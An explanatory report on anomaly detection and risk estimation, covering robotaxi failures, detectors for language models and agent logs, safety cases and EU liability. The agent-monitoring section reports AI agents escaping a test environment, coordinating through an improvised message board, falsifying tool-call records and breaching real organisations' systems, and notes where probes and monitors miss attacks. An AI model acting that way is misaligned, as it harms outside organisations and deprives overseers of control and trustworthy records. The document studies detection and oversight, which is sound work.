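Calculating a miss rate requires the number of hazards the cars met as well as the number they handled badly. The Austin school district had documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars by late November 2025, a figure that also appears in an NHTSA official's email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). The failure rate would be 1.9% if the cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses there, or 0.019% if they had met 100,000. In its recall query, NHTSA marked both the manufacturer's count and the total count of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

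Companies rarely publish successes, because a car that stops correctly at a flood produces no citation, collision or recall. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings at dark traffic signals is a useful exception. It still doesn't give a failure rate, because the 63 retrieved cars are a count of vehicles, not crossings.

Whether a failure becomes public also depends on who saw or recorded it. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for the agency's first school-bus investigation. The most detailed account of the Atlanta floods exists because a journalist was in the car. A similar failure on an empty street at night might leave evidence only in Waymo's logs. Koopman asks how many other problems Waymo has handled with a quick fix and no recall, but the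 number isn't in the public record.

Recalls can also arrive late. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted in May 2025, covers software older than a November 2024 release. California publishes yearly figures on how often safety drivers take control, but these are for cars on testing permits, which drove about 9 million miles in the latest year, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Commercial robotaxis have no safety driver, so there are no such interventions to count.

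Even detailed recall reports contain little information about detectors. Waymo left the cause entry blank in its flood and construction-zone reports, and gave no detector scores, thresholds or false-alarm rates in either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the San Antonio car's software rated deep water as nearly certain or only slightly likely. To measure a miss rate, a regulator would need records of every encounter with a defined hazard, including those that went well. Stopped school buses would be a good hazard to start with, because cameras on the buses could provide a count independent of the robotaxi company.

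## Anomaly detection for language models and software agents

The sign reader was trained on about 40,000 labelled images, so its developer can say fairly precisely what lies outside its training data. A large language model learns from much of the public web, so almost any prompt resembles something in its training data. Unusual inputs are even harder to define for a software agent, which is a language model that can also use tools such as a browser or a command line, because its own actions determine what it reads next.

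Resemblance to the training data is often the wrong thing to measure anyway. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news that receives a recipe. The model has probably read thousands of recipes, but a recipe is still out of place in that job. A request for help with a cyberattack may likewise resemble security articles the model has read. Developers therefore compare inputs or behaviour with a narrower reference:

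- the prompts that the system normally receives for its task
- the activations (the numbers that the network computes internally) that normal prompts produce
- the sequences of actions that an agent normally takes

### Scores computed from the text

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole text. Flagging prompts with a low likelihood mostly finds text that is hard to predict, such as an article full of unusual names. A plain recipe may well have a higher likelihood than that article, even if the system normally receives articles and not recipes. Image models had the same problem when they gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than the kinds of images they were trained on.

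*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that compares a pretrained language model with a fine-tuned version, meaning one trained further on the task's own texts. For a text x of n tokens, the score can be written as

s(x) = (ln p_pretrained(x) − ln p_fine-tuned(x)) / n

The figures below are invented averages per token.

| Text | ln p, pretrained | ln p, fine-tuned | Score from fine-tuned model alone | Ratio score s(x) |
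|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news article | −2.8 | −2.2 | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| News article with unusual names | −3.9 | −3.2 | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| Recipe | −2.0 | −2.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The article with unusual names looks most suspicious when only the fine-tuned model is used. Both models predict the names poorly, so the effect of the names cancels out in the ratio, and the recipe is flagged instead. The pretrained model stands in for the OOD density in the ratio r(x) described earlier. This is reasonable for ordinary text on other subjects, but works poorly for something like a corrupted file, which neither model predicts well.

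Another method turns each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and measures the angle between it and the embeddings of normal prompts. The survey calls this simple measure, cosine distance, highly effective. It explains that a language model's embeddings spread fairly evenly in all directions, which makes the angles between them informative.

Distances like this depend heavily on subject and style, so a prompt that asks the news summariser to invent a quotation may be very close to normal prompts. Averaging also hides short anomalies, because one strange sentence barely changes the average of a long text. *AP-OOD* uses information from individual tokens instead, and reports better detection in summarisation and translation.

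*Trajectory Guard* (2026) shows how much averaging can affect detection. It averaged the embeddings of the steps in agents' logs and applied three standard outlier detectors, all of which had F1 scores below 0.70 (F1 combines precision with the share of anomalies caught, and its maximum is 1). Training the embeddings to match each task with suitable steps raised F1 to about 0.82, but the improved detector transferred poorly between log formats. Changing the logging software could therefore weaken such a detector even if the agent stayed the same.

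### Scores computed from activations

A language model computes a vector of activations for each token at every layer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses these vectors much as the Mahalanobis score uses image features. It fits a statistical model to the activations that trusted prompts produce at chosen layers, then scores each new prompt by how poorly its activations fit that model.

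The paper also tries other quantities, such as an estimate of how much the activations affect the model's choice between "Yes" and "No". This estimate could help with a problem from the chest X-ray experiments, where large changes in the features sometimes did not affect any output.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates whether trusted data can account for a model's behaviour on a new input. Its main test was on backdoors, hidden behaviours planted during training and activated by a trigger. On language models, the method's AUROC was consistently above 0.98. However, a backdoor is a distinct mechanism inside the model, and the paper calls its evidence on other kinds of anomaly preliminary.

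If developers have examples of the behaviour they want to catch, they can train a **probe**, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and tested them on attack requests placed in or beside large amounts of ordinary code.

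| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores only | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Redesigned probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
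| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Suppose a probe scores each token of an attack request 5 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. A 50-token request alone averages 5. With 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around it, the average is about −0.9997, almost the same as for harmless code. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is still 5.

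Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring window creates many more chances of a false alarm. If one harmless ten-token window in a million exceeds the threshold, and windows are independent, about 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 windows will raise an alarm. This probably helps explain why the third probe in the table flagged so many ordinary long prompts.

The redesigned probe shows that developers can correct for a shift they know about. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the redesigned probe after comparing results on the test data, so its figures may be somewhat optimistic. The probe missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations, and flagged 6.71% of harmless cybersecurity questions.

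When setting thresholds, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They also tried sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the prompts for which the probe's output was uncertain, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large.

Smaller changes in the data can also hurt a probe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe fitted on competition problems (MATH) had an AUROC of only 0.630 on school word problems (GSM8K), although the language model stayed the same. A probe that describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of examples reached 0.753. On another task the two were about equal, at 0.783 for the standard probe and 0.779 for the similarity-based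 one.

Not every shift has this effect. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects errors in which a model attaches a fact from the prompt to the wrong person or thing. Across six models and three shifts, the probe kept an average advantage of 0.100 over the models' own confidence without being refitted. Each shift changed one aspect of the prompt, such as its vocabulary, so this was an easier test than moving to a different set of problems.

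Like outlier exposure, a probe depends on the examples its developers collected. An anomaly score fitted only to trusted prompts is better suited to detecting new kinds of attack.

### Scores computed from an agent's log

An agent's log records each tool call, including the tool's name, arguments and response. Each call can look normal even when the sequence does not. For example, reading a file and sending an email are both routine, but an agent that reads a confidential file and then emails it to a stranger has leaked data.

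Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, built a detector for such sequences:

1. Each call becomes a point in a graph. Lines connect consecutive calls, and also connect two calls if text from the first response reappears in the arguments of the second.
2. A small language model turns each call's arguments and response into 384 numbers each.
3. A neural network combines these numbers along the lines, then takes their average and maximum over the whole session.
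4. A classifier trained on labelled sessions estimates whether someone attacked the session.

The main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching a database. It has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered the tools' inputs, outputs, or both. Zavrak compared a random split of the sessions with a split in which no test task appeared in training.

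| What the detector used | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of the arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Different tasks use different tools, so with a random split the detector could do well partly by recognising the task. The results on new tasks are much more relevant to a company whose agents constantly receive new work. An ensemble of decision trees using the same text embeddings reached 0.975 on new tasks, so a large drop is not inevitable.

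Even that figure may be higher than the detector would achieve in real use. The attacked sessions all came from one language model and the normal ones from eight, so the detector may have learned to recognise the model as well as the attack. About 86% of the sessions were attacks, far more than a company would normally expect, so precision would be much lower in real use.

The detector also needs the complete session, so it can help an auditor but can't stop an attack in progress. *TrajAD* (2026) checks each step and halts the agent before the next one if it finds an anomaly. It learns from good runs that the researchers altered to include problems such as invalid parameters or endless loops, and real failures may look different. In its tests, general-purpose language models did poorly at spotting these anomalies, so simply asking such a model to review logs may be unreliable.

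Detectors also differ in how much of an agent's activity they can use. *TraceAegis* (2025) needs only the tool calls recorded at the network gateway, so it can be used when prompts and internal reasoning are confidential. However, it can't use plans the agent has written down but not yet acted on.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a monitor for sessions that may last hours or days. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. The company built it after a model in internal use took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed.

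To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company said the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity, but it gave no counts, miss rate or false-alarm rate. The model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time, and replaying known failures provides little evidence of how well the monitor would catch new ones.

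The severity ratings are also open to question. One action rated low-severity was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, but it did no damage because it timed out.

### How long unusual behaviour went unnoticed

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a timeline of the warning signs:

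| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs begin leaving notes for one another in an internal software store |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using this message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alarm leads staff to a serious compromise of the software store, which they take offline |
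| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | A further alarm prompts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and stops the tests |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the breach began, and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board. Better detectors alone would not have eliminated that delay. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the alarm to the test and its message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

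Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. Counting unusual requests across all runs might have revealed this activity sooner than scoring each agent separately.

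The choice of logs used to define normal behaviour would also have mattered. OpenAI says that the message board took the models outside their typical training distribution, but it also found that, in rare cases during training, agents had learned to use improvised channels of this kind. A monitor fitted to logs from June might therefore have classified such messages as normal.

Wijk and colleagues found false records of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. All of these cases were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A log-based detector therefore needs records that the agent cannot alter.

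OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which also reads the reasoning a model writes out before acting, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this claim in hindsight and gave no false-alarm rate, and the outside investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI has also changed its response to the most severe alarms, which directly addresses the decision made on 27 June. Staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

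Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest dated from April, at least twelve weeks before. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

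The three incidents involved only six runs, about 1 in 23,500, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would also have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs. The attacks might not have looked abnormal in the logs, because each test instructed the model to break into a fictional target. The anomaly was that the machines had internet access, contrary to the prompt. A simple alarm for any outside connection, like the position check in the aircraft monitor, could have caught this without distinguishing one attack from another.

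## Turning detector performance into a risk estimate

To estimate how often unfamiliar situations will end in harm, an operator needs to know the detector's miss rate, how often such situations occur, how often the model makes a dangerous mistake in them, and whether the fallback works after an alarm.

### The terms of the estimate

For a fleet of cars, the expected number of dangerous failures per million miles is

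R = f · e · (m + (1 − m) · b)

- f is the number of unfamiliar situations per million miles.
- e is the share of those situations in which the model makes a dangerous error.
- m is the share of those dangerous errors that the monitor misses.
- b is the share of the remaining errors, which the monitor does catch, for which the fallback fails.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a year and meets 200 unfamiliar situations per million miles, or 2,000 a year. If the model errs dangerously in 5% of them, it makes 100 dangerous errors a year. A monitor with a 10% miss rate misses 10 of those errors and catches 90. If the fallback fails in 10% of the 90 caught cases, the total is 19 dangerous failures a year, compared with 100 without a monitor.

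The formula leaves out any harm from false alarms. It also leaves out dangerous errors on familiar inputs, which need a separate estimate, and it gives all failures equal weight. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines risk by the probability and severity of a hazard, so a full estimate would weight each kind of failure by the harm it does.

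Developers can measure some of these terms before deployment much better than others.

| Term | Evidence before deployment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| f | Weather records, maps and trial mileage | Conditions that nobody has thought to count |
| e | Staged tests of each known condition | Real versions that are harder than the staged ones |
| m | The same tests, but only the runs in which the model errs dangerously | Kinds of error that the tests did not produce |
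| b | Alarms triggered on purpose, on a track or in simulation | Ice, traffic and other conditions that accompany real alarms |

The first term is the hardest to estimate. Hodge and colleagues list the frequency of departures from a system's design conditions among the open problems in safety assurance. The last term, b, is the easiest to estimate because engineers can test it by triggering an alarm at any time. It can also affect the risk more than the detector's miss rate does. In the robot-arm test described earlier, freezing the arm could not have prevented 60% of the critical events. With b = 60%, the fleet above would have 64 dangerous failures a year instead of 19, even though its monitor still misses only 10% of the errors.

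### Why the overall miss rate is the wrong number

A benchmark measures the miss rate over all OOD inputs, but the formula needs the miss rate on inputs where the model makes dangerous errors. These rates can differ greatly because monitors often share features, training data or sensors with the model. In the example below, the monitor misses 10% of unfamiliar situations overall.

| Unfamiliar situations in a year | Number | Missed by the monitor | Miss rate |
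|---|---|---|---|
| Model errs dangerously | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Model does not err dangerously | 1,900 | 140 | 7.4% |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |

The monitor cuts undetected dangerous errors from 100 to 60, a factor of 1.7. Using the 10% would give a factor of 10. With the original fallback, which fails 10% of the time, the fleet has 64 dangerous failures a year.

Only 5% of the situations involve a dangerous error, so in the worst case a monitor could miss every one of them and still have an overall miss rate of 10%. The overall rate therefore puts no useful limit on m when dangerous errors are rare. Dependence can also help the operator, since a monitor trained to predict dangerous errors may catch a larger share of them than of the harmless cases.

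### What two-channel systems show

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem when they use two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut down a reactor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why two channels that each fail on 1 demand in 1,000 do not make a system that fails on 1 in a million. A demand here is an occasion when the system has to act. Some demands are harder than others for both channels, so the probability that both fail is

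p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are the channels' chances of failing on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far those chances rise and fall together.

Two channels can fail together more often than independence would predict, even if they share no code. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of the hard ones, independently of the other, and on none of the rest. Each channel then fails on 0.1% of all demands. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent across all demands.

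Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance when one channel is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it might contain no faults that could cause a dangerous failure. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is a much simpler hard-wired system. If p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B is now the probability that the simple channel contains a fault that could cause a dangerous failure, the probability that both fail is at most p_A · p_B.

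Multiplying is valid here because the simple backup channel either has a fault or does not, so p_B does not vary with the difficulty of the demand. The bound also assumes the worst case, in which a faulty backup fails every time the main channel does.

Assessors then add a probability C for causes that make both channels fail, such as a mistaken safety requirement. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ each would lower their product to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. Some British assessors refuse to accept a value below roughly 10⁻⁵ for any system, however good the evidence.

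This result is of little use for learned OOD detectors. Once a detector has missed a dangerous error in testing, it is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no lower than it would be without the detector. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise restrict the simple product to channels that could be perfect. A check on whether an aircraft is within its permitted approach angles might qualify, but a neural network that scores camera images would not.

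A check can work as specified and still cause harm if its designers mistake unusual readings for false ones. In 1997, the monitoring system on American Airlines Flight 903 was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

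Littlewood and Rushby therefore give false alarms their own term in the risk of a monitored system:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ · (M₁ + F_A · P₁) + c₂ · (M₂ + F₂ · P₂)

The first part covers missed failures. Here c₁ is the cost of each missed failure, F_A is the failure rate of the main system, P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching failures, and M₁ is the rate of failures caused by shared parts such as sensors. The second part covers false alarms in the same way, with c₂ as the cost of each and F₂ as the rate at which an imperfect monitor raises them. If c₂ is small, as when an alarm only prompts pilots to check the fuel, a modestly reliable monitor is worth having. On Flight 903, c₂ was large, and Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this kind of monitor was probably the wrong design.

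### What a test without failures can establish

If a monitor's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all n independent test errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and the chance is even lower for higher miss rates. Engineers who see no misses in 300 such tests can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate. For n tests with no misses, the bound is approximately 3/n.

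| Claim about m, with 95% confidence | Dangerous errors needed, none missed | Situations to stage if 5% produce such an error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 580 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |

A single miss in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%. Exposing a bad monitor takes far fewer tests. If a monitor misses 60% of dangerous errors, it will miss about 12 out of 20, while engineers who assumed a 10% miss rate would expect two.

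For the bound to hold, Littlewood and Rushby require that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and that engineers can reliably judge whether each one passed. They consider it feasible to get credible evidence for failure probabilities as low as about 1 in 10,000, which requires about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests must also be independent, so 300 video frames of the same foggy sign don't count as 300 tests.

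Even a modest gap in test coverage can account for most of the upper bound on the monitor's miss rate. Suppose the 300 tests represent 80% of the dangerous errors that will occur in use, and the engineers know nothing about the other 20%. The monitor might miss all of those, so the upper bound is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%. Another 3,000 tests of the same kinds of error would barely reduce it.

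### How many miles would be enough

Road trials measure the whole chain at once, without separate estimates of f, e, m and b. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a test and used the same formula to calculate how long such a trial would have to be. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

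That is the best case. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which they would be involved in about 96 deaths. This would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish the safety of such cars before their release. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles without one would support a comparison.

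Even if none of Waymo's 170 million miles had involved a death, they would support only an upper bound of about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars drove those miles with many versions of the software, so an engineer who wants evidence about the current version also has to argue that the miles driven with earlier versions are relevant to it.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the large figures. Using real-world crash data, Young concludes that validating a target for fatal crashes with 95% confidence takes only millions of miles in California, the United States and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes. Counting failure-free miles can't produce the lower figures, because five million miles without a death would still be consistent with a rate as high as 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the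 American average. Young's result must therefore depend on further assumptions or a different comparison, and it doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic.

A better criticism is that nobody starts from complete ignorance about a car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that mileage should be added to the confidence that developers already have from design and testing, though it concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. Suppose a new car has either a good death rate of 0.2 per 100 million miles or a bad one of 5, and it drives 50 million miles without a death. An assessor who began with a 10% probability that the car was bad should now put it at 1%, and one who began at 50% should put it at 8%. The driving lowers both estimates, but the second is still eight times the first.

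### Using a detector as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers of safety-critical systems write one before deployment and must keep it valid afterwards. In it, they divide the system's overall safety target into requirements for each component, including the detector.

The formula above can also be used to find the highest miss rate the detector can have. If the target is at most 2 dangerous failures per million miles, with f = 200, e = 5% and b = 10%, the monitor may miss at most 11% of the model's dangerous errors. If the target is 1 per million, even a perfect monitor would only just meet it, and the developer would do better to improve the model or the fallback.

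Paterson and Habli, two of the three authors of the review by Hodge and colleagues, also helped write AMLAS, a method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. It follows the stages of development, and Hodge and colleagues describe what a detector can contribute along the way:

1. **Specification.** Developers define the ODD and set numerical requirements for the detector.
2. **Data.** They use OOD methods to look for gaps in the training data and for examples that do not belong there.
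3. **Training and verification.** They look for regions where the model is unreliable, and independent testers check it on separate data. The frequency and accuracy of OOD detection can be part of the criteria for release.
4. **Deployment.** They specify what the system should do after each kind of alarm and when to update the model.
5. **Operation.** The system records violations of the assumptions behind the safety case, which may force the developers to return to the first stage.

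If the third stage exposes a region that the model handles badly, developers can collect more data or narrow the ODD. For example, a car that cannot read signs in thick fog might be approved only for clear weather. This restriction reduces f if something reliably keeps the car out of fog.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a good detection score as proof of safety. They note that some researchers equate OOD inputs with unsafe ones and ID inputs with safe ones. In the terms used here, a safety case that cites only the overall miss rate omits e and assumes that m is the same for every input.

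Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, recommends measuring risk against coverage, which is closer to what the safety case needs. Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the model's error rate on those inputs. Plotting the two at different thresholds shows a safety engineer what share of inputs the monitor has to reject to reach a given error rate. The three aircraft monitors described earlier, for example, gave a risk of 17.7% at a coverage of 59%. Henriksson and colleagues also applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that has an outlier detector as one of its safety measures.

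### What the technical standards ask for

Car makers have long used ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. It rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether someone can still control it. Henriksson reports that for the most serious hazards, about two-thirds of the standard's software techniques either do not apply to machine learning or need adapting. One such technique is to corrupt a value deliberately and check whether the system still works, which reveals little about a network with millions of weights.

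ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. Developers following it search for unknown dangerous scenarios, classify them and reduce their risk. In 2023, Henriksson complained that neither this standard nor ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles that was then in preparation, explained how to evaluate safety measures for deep-learning models. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024.

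Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, developers should track measurements in use that would show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants should monitor whether inputs stay within the operating limits and alert users when they do not. These documents do not set an acceptable miss rate, so the developer has to choose one and justify it for the particular system.

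### Whether the number is false precision

Such an estimate depends on f, the number of unfamiliar situations per million miles, which nobody knows. If f could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, the estimate can vary by a factor of 100, and quoting a single figure of 6.4 failures per million miles is misleading.

Khlaaf raises a related objection to failure statistics in general. Hardware parts wear out at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software fails systematically. Given the same input in the same state, it makes the same mistake until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf argues that measuring random failure rates is therefore a poor way to find those design faults.

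Littlewood and Rushby's framework provides a partial answer. Even if the software is entirely predictable, the situations it meets are not, so it can have a probability of failing on a randomly chosen one. But that probability is meaningful only for a stable mix of situations, and an OOD detector is supposed to catch changes in the mix. Khlaaf is also right that a failure rate does not identify the fault, so developers need to investigate individual failures as well as count them.

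An honest estimate gives bounds for each term instead of a single value. R rises with every term, so putting in the upper bounds gives an upper bound for R. Littlewood and Rushby describe a rule for a similar case as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If each of the four bounds has 95% confidence, the four 5% doubts add up to 20%, so the bound on R has at least 80% confidence, even if the errors in the bounds are correlated. However, a bound on f from past data holds only under conditions like those in the data.

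Developers can also work backwards from a target failure rate to the number of unfamiliar situations the system can tolerate. With e = 5%, m = 60% and b = 10%, 3.2% of unfamiliar situations end in a dangerous failure, so a target of 2 failures per million miles allows about 62 such situations per million miles. Developers can count the situations that the fleet recognises as unfamiliar, and if there are more than 62 per million miles, the safety case is wrong. A lower count is weaker evidence in its favour, because it leaves out situations that nobody noticed.

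Comparing two designs often doesn't require f, because both would meet the same number of unfamiliar situations, but the mix of situations still matters. Suppose design X fails to prevent harm after 20% of the model's dangerous errors in fog and 70% of those involving strange objects, while design Y fails after 40% of both. X is safer only if fog accounts for more than 60% of the dangerous errors. Engineers can choose between the designs if they have good evidence about whether that share is above or below 60%, but an insurer setting a premium needs a precise frequency.

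Field records can narrow the range over time. If a fleet has logged 1,000 unfamiliar situations and 80 of them were of a kind seen only once, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about 8% by the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method. This estimate works only while conditions stay roughly the same and for situations that reach the log. If situations are logged only when the monitor raises an alarm, the log will omit those the monitor misses, so the operator also has to review a random sample of ordinary driving.

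## Liability when a monitor fails to warn

A person hurt because a monitor failed to warn can sue even if the developer had judged the monitor's known miss rate acceptable. The outcome depends on the country, on whether the claim concerns a product or someone's conduct, and often on what the monitor recorded.

Suppose a German hospital buys a new classifier in January 2027. The classifier moves chest X-rays that seem to show a collapsed lung to the front of the radiologists' queue. In March the hospital replaces its X-ray machine. The new images have a different contrast, and the share of collapsed lungs that the classifier misses rises from 8% to 30%. A drift monitor sold with the classifier compares each week's images with a reference sample. Its score climbs from 0.2 to 0.7, but the maker had set the alarm threshold at 0.8, so nobody gets a warning. In June the classifier ranks a patient's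 X-ray as routine, a radiologist reads it nine hours later, and the delay causes lasting harm.

| Party | Basis of a claim in the EU | What the patient would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's maker | Product liability | A defect, the injury and a causal link |
| Monitor's maker, if it is another company | Product liability for a component | That a defect in the monitor made the whole product defective, the injury and a causal link |
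| Hospital | Negligence or contract, under national law | Careless conduct or a breach of contract, the injury and a causal link |
| X-ray machine's maker | Product liability | A defect in the machine, which a normal difference in contrast probably isn't |

### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability is strict, so the patient doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly extends it to software. The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved forward by one day. A classifier that went on sale in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software. For some years, two patients with the same injury could have different rights because one hospital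 bought its software earlier.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. Hospitals replace X-ray machines regularly, so the maker should have expected a change of this kind. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider its failure to do so, and a drift monitor has little other purpose. But this is only one factor, and a court could reasonably find that nobody is entitled to expect a monitor to catch every change, especially if the instructions explained which changes it tends to miss.

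The maker's responsibility also continues after the sale. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, or the lack of an update needed for safety, that was still within their control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. In the example, the maker could have sent the hospital a lower threshold or a recalibrated model, so it would struggle to argue that the classifier worked well until someone changed the X-ray machine. It could reply that it had no way of knowing about the new machine, but that reply would be weaker if the monitor sent its scores to the maker every week.

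Carelessness by the hospital doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. A contract between the maker and the hospital can't limit the patient's claim either. The hospital could itself count as a manufacturer if, without the maker's consent, it had retrained the classifier in a way that the maker had not foreseen and that made it more dangerous.

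### What the patient has to prove

The patient has no access to the monitor's scores. Under the European Union's directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

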